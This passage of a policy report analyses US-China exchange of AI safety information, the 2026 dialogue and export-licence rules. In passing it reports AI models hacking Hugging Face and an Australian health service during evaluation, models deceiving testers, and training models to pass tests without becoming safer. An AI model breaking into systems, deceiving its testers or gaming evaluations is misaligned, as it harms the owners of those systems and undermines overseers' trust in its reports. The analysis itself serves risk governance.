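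The Soviet case supports only a modest version of this policy, since American officials shared little more than an idea. Moreover, a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes the system more useful. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Companies then used the method to turn erratic text generators into popular commercial chatbots. Because the researchers had published it, Chinese companies could use it too.

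### The talks of 2024

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest. Sandia had some experience of what a more productive exchange required, because it had helped to equip the nuclear security centre near Beijing.

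One problem was that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments also had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, whereas Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

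Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the commission had recommended. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes its end mainly to how the governments had staffed it. The State Department post held by one of the channel's two American leaders also disappeared.

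### The agreement of September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China then announced a new AI dialogue. The first session took place in the United States that September, during the eighth round of trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry described the session as part of the trade consultation mechanism. This gives the AI talks a place in regular meetings between senior officials but also exposes them to trade disputes like the one that stopped licences for nuclear plant parts in 2025.

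Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to discuss protocols and agree on the main risks, including attacks by non-state groups and out-of-control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. That summer, models belonging to the American company OpenAI had already hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models anyone can download and run. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

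Trump was less enthusiastic. On 24 September, the day he and Xi spoke at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. A few hours later, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted Trump's public resistance with his Treasury secretary's proposal for a formal notification system.

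The governments announced the result at the end of the three-day summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article, quotes both official texts, which match closely. The two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

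The other difference was the name for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI". Trump uses the new term for the whole field, including chatbots already in use. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so an American announcement of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could mislead readers about its scope.

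Neither government said how serious an incident would have to be before one country had to warn the other, or what the warning would contain (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These gaps make the duty to warn easy to avoid. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and did no damage, officials could reasonably disagree about whether to warn Beijing.

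A reporter suggested to Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the agreement reflected American ideas more than Chinese ones, since China had favoured broader, multilateral rules on ethics and human control. Guo replied on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating through the dialogue, but the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

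### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the text the Treasury released. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command of them. They would also set up a direct channel for either country to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models.

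This went further than the September announcement. A warning can be given in a short telephone call, but useful advice on testing may include unpublished details of what testers ask a model to do and how they judge the results. Bessent also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether companies would take part or what they could disclose. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

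Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for closer coordination against its security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments hold to it, the agreement would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force.

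It is less clear whether the promised round of the officials' dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but his account afterwards covered what the presidents had agreed and did not describe a separate session on testing or incidents. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That report is weak evidence, since Bessent listed no such agreement and Trump used the same trip to oppose global rules for AI. Neither government is known to have put the incident channel into operation by early December. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

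### What a company may tell a Chinese developer

The agreed channel connects governments. An American company that discovers a danger in a Chinese model could tell the US government, which might pass the warning on. To warn the developer directly, the company must follow US export law, mainly the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover most technology with both civilian and military uses.

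Unlike Part 810, these regulations generally let Americans send China technology that is not on Commerce's control list, unless the recipient or intended use triggers another restriction. Much AI safety information therefore probably needs no licence today. A special licence could make exchange harder if officials required it for conversations that are already legal.

The control list includes advanced chips and the knowledge needed to make them. In January 2025 Commerce added the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models, but in May it announced that it would rescind that rule. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A company seldom has to send chips or weights to explain a safety problem. If an American tester finds that a Chinese chatbot will give instructions for making a nerve agent, the tester can describe the failure without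 revealing how any American model works.

Whether sharing AI safety information requires a licence may depend more on who receives it than on what it contains. Commerce keeps an Entity List of organizations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and sending them even technology that is not on its export control list usually requires a licence. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of AI models. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on catastrophic AI risks. As with CGN, the restriction can keep safety information from an organization whose safety matters a great deal.

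Commerce has sometimes made exceptions for warnings. After it put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it temporarily let American companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. It made a narrower version of that permission permanent in 2020. Its controls on technology for hacking software also exclude information exchanged to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. These exceptions fit an AI incident warning better than anything in Part 810 does, and an official who wanted to permit such warnings could start from them. But Commerce wrote them for flaws in software and networks, so a company could not safely assume that they cover a warning about a model that deceives its testers.

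The export regulations do not cover published information, so a company can post a safety method on its website and even an organization on the Entity List may read it. Part 810 has the same exclusion. Suppose an AI company finds a sequence of questions that makes several models explain how to produce a dangerous virus. Publishing the sequence would avoid the export rules, but would give it to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Sending it privately to the affected Chinese developers would be safer, but might require a licence.

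The government's conduct in June 2026 gave companies another reason for caution. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main American competitors, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the wider result as a licensing system in practice. Although the case concerned access to models rather than warnings about them, it showed that Commerce was willing to use its export powers quickly against a leading AI company. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

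Several questions therefore remain for a company that wants to share an unpublished finding. The regulations control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. A bare warning that a model behaves dangerously may not qualify, while instructions for retraining the model are more likely to. A developer that is not on the Entity List faces further restrictions if it belongs to a group that is, or if it works for military intelligence. The company can ask Commerce for advice, but an answer that takes weeks is of little use if an agent is already attacking someone's computers. Bessent's speech and the September announcement also leave unclear whether the government wants companies to share such findings.

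### Whether exchange serves American security

The clearest benefit of exchange is protection from accidents that cross borders. People outside China use Chinese models, so faults in those models can harm them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's models. The American models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. Companies outside China that depend on Chinese models in an emergency benefit when Chinese developers know about dangerous faults.

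Warnings can also keep a technical accident from becoming a political crisis. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect the US government. A quick call that identified the agent and explained how to stop it could limit the damage and the suspicion. Samm Sacks of the Washington think tank New America told ThePrint before the September talks that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents together would be an important start. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, went further and recommended that the two governments also look for ways to share AI research.

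Bessent himself gave one of the main arguments against exchange when he said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Safety exchange could reduce that lead, because a good test shows developers where a model fails, which they need to know to improve it. A Chinese company that received American tests could use them to make its next product more reliable, or to train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. Incident reports may also show a rival's hackers which American defences failed.

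The meetings themselves also carry a risk, as the Cox committee warned about the laboratory exchanges. AI researchers know things that companies and intelligence services would pay for, and a specialist who spends several days comparing test methods with Chinese colleagues may reveal more in conversation than the approved slides contain.

Both sides are partly right, but they tend to have different exchanges in mind. Supporters usually cite a warning about a particular danger, while critics worry more about teaching a competitor how to build better systems. The September agreement on incidents fits the supporters' example. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is closer to what critics worry about, though much depends on how detailed those exchanges become.

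The benefit also depends on why a Chinese model is unsafe. An American warning could help at once if the developer does not know about a fault, but it will achieve little if the developer knows and releases the model anyway to keep up with competitors. American companies face similar commercial pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, but a foreign government would find it harder to check a promise to slow down than a warning about a fault.

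Chip controls complicate the bargaining. Xi came to Washington in September hoping that Trump would loosen them, but on the Monday before the Shenzhen summit the Commerce Department tightened them, including for chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between the tighter controls and the agreement on human control of military AI, but other countries may. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new international AI organization, warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Chinese officials who share that suspicion may doubt even sound American advice about which models are too dangerous to release.

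## Which AI safety information a licence could cover

A rule that allowed warnings about AI dangers but not methods for building better systems might satisfy many supporters and critics of exchange with China, but someone would have to define the difference. The Energy Department has defined a similar difference for nuclear reactors. To decide whether safety help qualifies for its fast track, the department considers whether the plant already exists, whether the help serves a recognized standard, and whether it would also improve the reactor's design or output.

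A similar rule for AI would be most useful where export law is unclear or restricts sharing, as with a warning to a Chinese developer on the Entity List.

### Released models and models in training

A released model is the obvious equivalent of an existing plant. A licence could then let Americans give advice about released models but not about models still in training. Officials could apply this rule easily, since anyone can see whether a model has been released.

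But a released model is less finished than a completed power station. Developers keep updating it and users discover new abilities in it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, notes in comparing AI models with cars. If an American explains to a Chinese company why the company's chatbot deceives testers, the company can use the explanation in its next update and its next model.

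AI models can also do harm before they are released. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reported. If it had entered a Chinese system, a licence that covered only released models might not have allowed a warning to China.

A better rule would distinguish between a fault in one identified model and a general method for training models. An American who tells a developer that its model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus is describing a fault, whether or not the model is on sale. Teaching the developer how to train models to refuse such requests is closer to giving design advice. This distinction is harder to check than a release date, but it fits the nuclear rule's likely purpose of protecting design knowledge.

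### Which standard

Part 810 accepts national standards and widely accepted international ones. AI has many published frameworks, but few specify capabilities a model must not have.

RAND names two general frameworks for managing AI risk: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Risk Management System of a Chinese industry alliance. NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models was in its second public draft when *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cited it in March 2026. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, includes the risk of losing control of AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization should manage its AI work but does not set a level of danger at which the organization must stop.

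The closest thing to a shared standard may be the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess severe risks and decide in advance which would be unacceptable. Zhipu, now on the Entity List, signed them. In practice, Western laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, but Chinese laboratories had not systematically adopted this approach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still described the standards and procedures for the most serious risks as confined to a few countries.

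Hardly any information would qualify if a licence required a detailed common standard, but almost all of it would if the licence accepted any published framework. In Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggests something in between. The two countries would agree on nonbinding guidelines for releasing advanced models, including limits on the help models give with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. He wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users pick whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions.

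A licence could refer to the same guidelines. Until they exist, the United States could write its own short list of dangers and check whether the information addresses one of them. This test would be weaker than Part 810's, but it would exclude a supplier who claims only that a product makes AI "more reliable".

### How much capability comes with the safety

The Energy Department kept efficiency improvements out of the fast track. A similar exclusion would rule out a great deal of AI safety work, because other safety methods besides training on human feedback can also improve a model. According to RAND, a test of how well a model can hack computers could also help to train a model to hack, and interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially valuable to Chinese companies that cannot buy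 enough advanced chips.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, would weigh a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he writes that if a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. This is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability on one scale. A technique may also halve the dangerous answers on one test and do nothing on another, and a licence applicant would naturally report the more flattering result.

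Officials could still recognize clear cases. A developer can remove dangerous biology from a model's training data, or train a finished model to forget it. Either method should make the model less capable in that field. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called filtering training data promising against complex harms such as help with weapons, although developers can't be sure they have removed everything. Explaining the general method would give a rival little advantage. The exact list of what to remove is more sensitive, because someone who wants to build a weapon could use it to find out what to study.

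*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concluded that improvements in safety and capability are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general progress alone.

Safety help could also increase danger even if the model gains no new abilities. American officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, and RAND suggests that more controllable AI could encourage China to use it in riskier military roles. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that techniques for controlling a model in fine detail may prevent an AI takeover but make misuse by the model's owner more likely. Applied consistently, this argument would rule out most safety help, including advice to reactor operators, since a country with safer reactors may build more of them.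 It is more persuasive as a reason to share information about particular faults rather than general methods of control.

### What rivals could share

The nuclear questions also leave some risks out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, published by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues in April 2025, identifies four risks of working with a rival. Joint research might advance dangerous AI everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might also expose secrets from another field. For example, a joint study of AI attacks on a country's digital infrastructure could require that country to describe how the infrastructure works. A partner might also use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

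They then applied these risks to four areas of work:

| Area | Examples of the risks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may build in a way to cheat | Lower |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | A country may shape the rules to favour its own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | A partner may use it to build more capable AI, or tamper with it | Higher |
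| Evaluations: tests of a model's abilities and behaviour | Testers may reveal how to get more out of a model, or secrets about weapons and networks | Higher |

Verification ranks as easier than evaluation partly because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about, while evaluators try to find out something new. For example, inspectors might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model without learning how it trained the model.

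The harder areas include some easy work, such as comparing tests for false or biased answers, which rivals could do safely. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid these areas. Their study did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so its ranking cannot show which areas are most worthwhile. For example, two governments could agree on a definition of "AI incident" at little risk, but the definition alone would not prevent an accident.

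ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* ranked topics by value and feasibility. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse ranked near the top, because the two governments' interests mostly align and specialists can discuss the technical details. The two rankings are compatible if officials share only part of what they know about testing for such misuse.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which brought together scientists from several regions, also recommends cooperation on verification, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. It cites Bucknall's study, so its recommendations are not independent support for that study's findings.

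### A working test

An official who had to decide on a particular request could ask four questions:

1. Which danger does the information address, and in which model or kind of model?
2. What else could China do with it, if its armed forces and every Chinese developer also had it?
3. Would it reveal other secrets, such as the weaknesses of American models or computer networks?
4. Would a less detailed version make people just as safe?

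The first question replaces the nuclear rule's requirements about existing plants and standards, and the second replaces its exclusion of improvements to design and output. Answering the second question means assuming that the information will spread, because the US government believes Chinese companies may have to help China's armed forces and because nobody can stop a recipient from copying a file. A licence should not cover information that is safe to share only while one company keeps it secret.

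The last question would probably be the most useful, since an official could use it to narrow a request instead of refusing it. Sheehan suggests something similar for talks between governments, where participants can discuss their general approach to testing if a technical exchange is too risky.

### Five requests

Applied to five items that an American company or laboratory might want to send to China, the test gives these results:

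| Item | Closest nuclear case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about an incident | Emergency help | Allow |
| Method for testing biological misuse | Teaching risk assessment | Allow the test's design but not its contents |
| Results of that test on a named model | Findings from one plant | Allow for the recipient's model, but not details about American ones |
| Interpretability software with source code | Source code for reactor programs | Refuse unless it is public |
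| Engineers on loan to a Chinese laboratory | CGN's hired consultants | Refuse |

A useful **warning** identifies the system, describes what it is doing and explains how to stop it. If an American AI agent is attacking a Chinese hospital, the hospital needs to know which flaw the agent is using, but not how the company trained the agent. A quick explanation also reduces the chance that Beijing will mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raises this danger in *China US launch AI dialogue*.

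The warning may sometimes have to include dangerous information, because a Chinese developer may need the exact questions that make its model give harmful answers in order to fix the fault. An American company should be able to send those questions, but not its whole collection of techniques for defeating safeguards.

Some parts of a **method for testing biological misuse** are much riskier to share than others. In one common design, testers give some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups plan a laboratory task. An American could explain how to choose the volunteers, prevent cheating and grade the answers without teaching anyone biology. Sharing the tasks and reference answers would be riskier, because experts wrote them to capture the knowledge that a weapon maker lacks. The Carnegie Endowment would similarly let the two countries discuss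 how to organize "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not how testers get sensitive information out of a model or what specialist biology they use.

The techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can be valuable in themselves. Models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers now build this instruction into some products. A scored test could also guide someone trying to make a model better at designing weapons.

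Without the tasks, a Chinese laboratory would have to write its own, which takes time and scarce experts, and it might do this badly. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Americans can run the full test on those models in the United States and send only the findings. Even good tests have limits, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warned that current ones could not rule out a harmful ability.

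Whether to share a test's **results** depends mainly on whose model it is. A Chinese developer that learns its model gives serious help with one stage of making a weapon can restrict that kind of answer. A developer that hasn't seen the questions will find it harder to train the model just to pass the test. The results should go to the developer privately, because a terrorist could use them to choose a model. They should also name the exact version tested, since an update may change the results.

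Detailed results for an American model would show China what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. One leading developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says the developer aims to give "appropriate government authorities" relevant information about serious risks, which may include evaluation results, but this does not commit it to telling a rival government. There is still a case for sharing a summary. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that rivals who exchange updates on their models' abilities can better judge whether the other is close to something catastrophic. But this is a decision for the government, not for one company seeking a licence. A more cautious option, described in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, is for each country to use the same tests and keep its own results private.

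**Interpretability software** could help a Chinese developer find harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers had demonstrated this only as a proof of concept. In early 2026 such methods were not yet common or known to work as well as other forms of evaluation. With the source code, the developer could also adapt the software to study and improve its own designs. The 2018 nuclear policy ruled out all transfers of source code for a similar reason.

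Sending a working copy without the source code, as a company can with reactor software, is a poor compromise for interpretability software. The copy might still work on many models, and the Chinese developer would have reason to fear a backdoor. For joint verification projects, Bucknall and colleagues recommend addressing that fear by developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws. The same reasoning suggests that the American company should either publish its interpretability software, so that no licence is necessary and anyone can inspect it, or not export it at all. Without exporting the software, the company could still use it to examine a published Chinese model and report any dangerous behaviour.

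**Lending engineers** is the hardest kind of help to limit. Over several months, the engineers would help colleagues with problems as they arose, and an experienced engineer's advice about which experiments to skip could save a Chinese laboratory a lot of computing power. CGN bought this kind of tacit knowledge from its consultants. No official could review it in advance, and the engineers couldn't take it back when they left. A short visit to help contain a runaway AI system would be easier to limit, because the task and the end date would be clear.

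Refusing loans reduces the regular contact between engineers that Ding considers necessary. Short workshops with a fixed subject could preserve some of that contact, as Stanford's did. RAND thinks even meetings that only restate points of agreement may help later cooperation.

### How AI models differ from reactors

The nuclear comparison is weakest in four places. One is that **information is easy to copy**. Someone who copies a reactor drawing still needs factories, materials and years of work to use it, but someone who receives a program for testing AI may be able to run it the same afternoon. Revoking a licence would therefore achieve even less than it does under Part 810. The best response is to license only information whose spread throughout China would be acceptable, as the working test requires. Easy copying also helps, because one warning can quickly reach every developer whose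 system has the same fault.

Withholding information could still be useful. Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods themselves eventually, as RAND accepts, but a few months' lead could matter if AI begins to advance much faster.

AI models also have no fixed site. Part 810 can limit help to a particular power station, but a copy of a model can run in any suitable data centre. Supporters of international controls reply that training the most advanced models takes large numbers of chips, which governments can track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China first exchange information about their systems and then test verification methods together. Tracking chips would help governments find where companies train large models, but not every copy of a finished one. *The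 Closing Window* also warns that limits based on the computing power used in training could become less effective.

For a licence, the identity of the model matters more than its location. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file that holds a model's weights, and any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. A licence could therefore use the fingerprint to specify one exact version, but the developer might need to amend the licence after every update.

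There is also no inspectorate for AI like the IAEA. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the official dialogue to avoid arms-control-style negotiations and exclude access to American models, so the dialogue could not easily create an inspectorate. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes an alternative in which a neutral body sets standards and authorized auditors test models against them. The United States could require cloud companies and websites that distribute models to accept foreign open models only if they pass. This would not require Beijing's agreement, and it would give Chinese developers who wanted American users a commercial reason to care about the tests.

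Auditors could check whether a model was safe, but not whether its developer had passed American advice to the Chinese army. IAEA inspectors can't check whether reactor know-how has been passed on in this way either. The lack of an AI inspectorate is therefore a serious obstacle to a treaty limiting AI, but a smaller one to a licence for safety information.

The most serious difference is that AI safety and capability research share methods. Reactor safety and reactor design also overlap, and CGN hired some of the same experts for both. But an AI researcher may use the same code and experiments to find out why a model deceives people and to make it better at mathematics. Ding similarly says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that the data used to monitor a model's safety is hard to separate from information that matters for developing it.

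Much of this research is already public. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI research more than those of any other two countries, and export law does not cover what they publish. A licence is therefore less important for published methods, but an official must still judge unpublished ones.

A developer can act on many useful kinds of safety information, such as a warning or a test result, without learning how Americans build their models. This supports licensing a short list of such items, but not "AI safety research" in general. Under a licence that broad, a company could describe almost any improvement to a model as a safety measure, much as the Energy Department complained that nuclear suppliers had done with their services.

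## How an AI safety licence would be granted, limited and checked

A short list of AI safety information that Americans may share with China would achieve little unless officials could administer it quickly and catch abuse. No agency or research group is known to have published a complete design for such a licence. Most of the features suggested here are inferred from the nuclear record and from how the Commerce Department works now. A few are other people's proposals, which are credited by name.

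### Opposite legal defaults

The Atomic Energy Act forbids Americans to help with a Chinese reactor unless the government has authorized it, so every general authorization in Part 810 lets companies do work that would otherwise be illegal. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, by contrast, technology can generally be exported unless Commerce has restricted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) describes the main powers the 2018 Act gives Commerce, which are to regulate exports and to keep lists of foreign recipients and uses that threaten American security.

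A licence copied word for word from Part 810 would therefore ban many conversations about AI safety that are now legal, then allow some of them again after a delay. The current rules became even less restrictive on 19 November 2026, when Commerce formally removed AI model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

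But Commerce can change the default for one company by sending an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, as Lawfare explains. It used one against Anthropic in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak, because someone who sends a model a question receives only the answer, not the model's weights or source code. That argument would be weaker for a safety finding, because the recipient does receive the information.

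An AI safety rule should therefore start by stating that it adds no licence requirement. It would apply where existing law requires a licence, as for a company on the Entity List, and where a company wants written confirmation that it may go ahead. This would also fit more easily with White House policy. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the executive order of June 2026 explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models, although the action against Anthropic followed soon afterwards.

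Commerce would probably not need a new law. Its regulations already contain "licence exceptions", which work much like the general authorizations in Part 810, and it can announce presumptions of approval. In September 2025 it created a new exception for Syria and began to presume approval for exports there that support services such as water supply and telecommunications, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

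### Who would decide

Under Part 810, the Secretary of Energy decides on each request, the State Department can veto it, and other agencies give advice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences after the Departments of Defense, Energy and State have reviewed the applications. The simplest arrangement for AI safety licences would keep BIS in charge and ask State to concur once, when the government writes the list of shareable information, rather than on every application. State could still object to an unusual request through the ordinary review.

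Finding someone who can judge the technology is harder. The Energy Department can ask its national laboratories whether a reactor procedure really concerns safety. The natural equivalent for AI is the testing centre inside Commerce, recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is poorly equipped for the job. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Commerce hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

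In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move might bring the centre more attention and money, but critics fear political influence over its findings. An official who reports to the White House may find it hard to call a transfer safe during a dispute with Beijing, or dangerous just before a summit.

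A partial remedy would be to put the centre's technical opinion in the file in writing and require BIS to answer it before deciding otherwise. The Energy Department's laboratories could review biological and nuclear questions, since the department already takes part in Commerce's reviews. Congress could also establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June.

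The agency formally responsible for a licence may not be the one that actually decides. When BIS announced its November rule on chips in foreign data centres, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue and the trade talks with China, so his department would know what Beijing had agreed to, but it might be tempted to use safety permissions as leverage.

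### Whether Commerce could cope

BIS is slower than it was, though official averages and exporters' own experience differ a great deal:

| Measure | Days |
|---|---|
| Official average, fiscal 2023 | 38 |
| Official average, 2024 | 60 |
| Official average, 2025 | 62 |
| Survey median, firms for which China is a main export market | 210 |
| Survey median, other firms | 135 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, and the others from CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. In a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted the 38 days with the 62 and blamed the bureau's current leaders. The 2024 figure weakens her argument by showing that most of the increase came before those leaders took over.

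The official average also hides delays to licences for China, which are the cases that matter here. Several exporters told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that officials were holding these licences at the last stage while awaiting guidance from the bureau's leaders. The CSIS survey had only 31 useful responses, mostly from large semiconductor firms, and firms with complaints were more likely to reply. But Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported similar problems from a separate survey, in which 71 percent of responding companies had experienced delays with licences for China and 31 percent had waited one to two years for a licence. Zheng's organization, the US-China Business Council, represents companies that want faster approvals.

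Staff losses are part of the problem. The unit that writes the rules and issues licences had 218 employees in the 2025 budget request, and nearly a fifth have since left, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to a Bloomberg investigation that TTNews published as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, also insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control by the administration had caused a backlog.

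More money would not automatically help, because Congress gave most of the latest increase to enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the law forbids fees for export licences, so Commerce can't charge applicants for faster service. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the bureau had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016 and did not give the other reviewing agencies easy access to all the relevant files. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations, but told the auditors in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

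An AI safety scheme should settle as many cases as possible in advance through standing permissions and leave individual review for the few that need judgment, because a scheme that sent every request through this office would probably fail. CSIS similarly recommends letting career staff decide routine, low-risk cases.

### Warn first, report afterwards

For incidents, the precedent is Part 810's emergency clause, which lets a company help with a radiological emergency 48 hours after notifying the Energy Department if officials have not replied. But an AI agent can do a lot of damage in 48 hours, so a company should be able to warn a Chinese developer or victim at once, then have two days to send Commerce a copy of everything it said.

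The AI permission would have to drop two other conditions in the nuclear clause. The clause covers only safeguarded facilities, which have no AI equivalent, and it requires officials to decide that nobody else can meet the emergency. The permission would also have to name the Entity List, because Commerce's ordinary licence exceptions usually don't apply to companies on it. In return, the permission would cover only the warning, not weights, source code, training methods or the weaknesses of American models.

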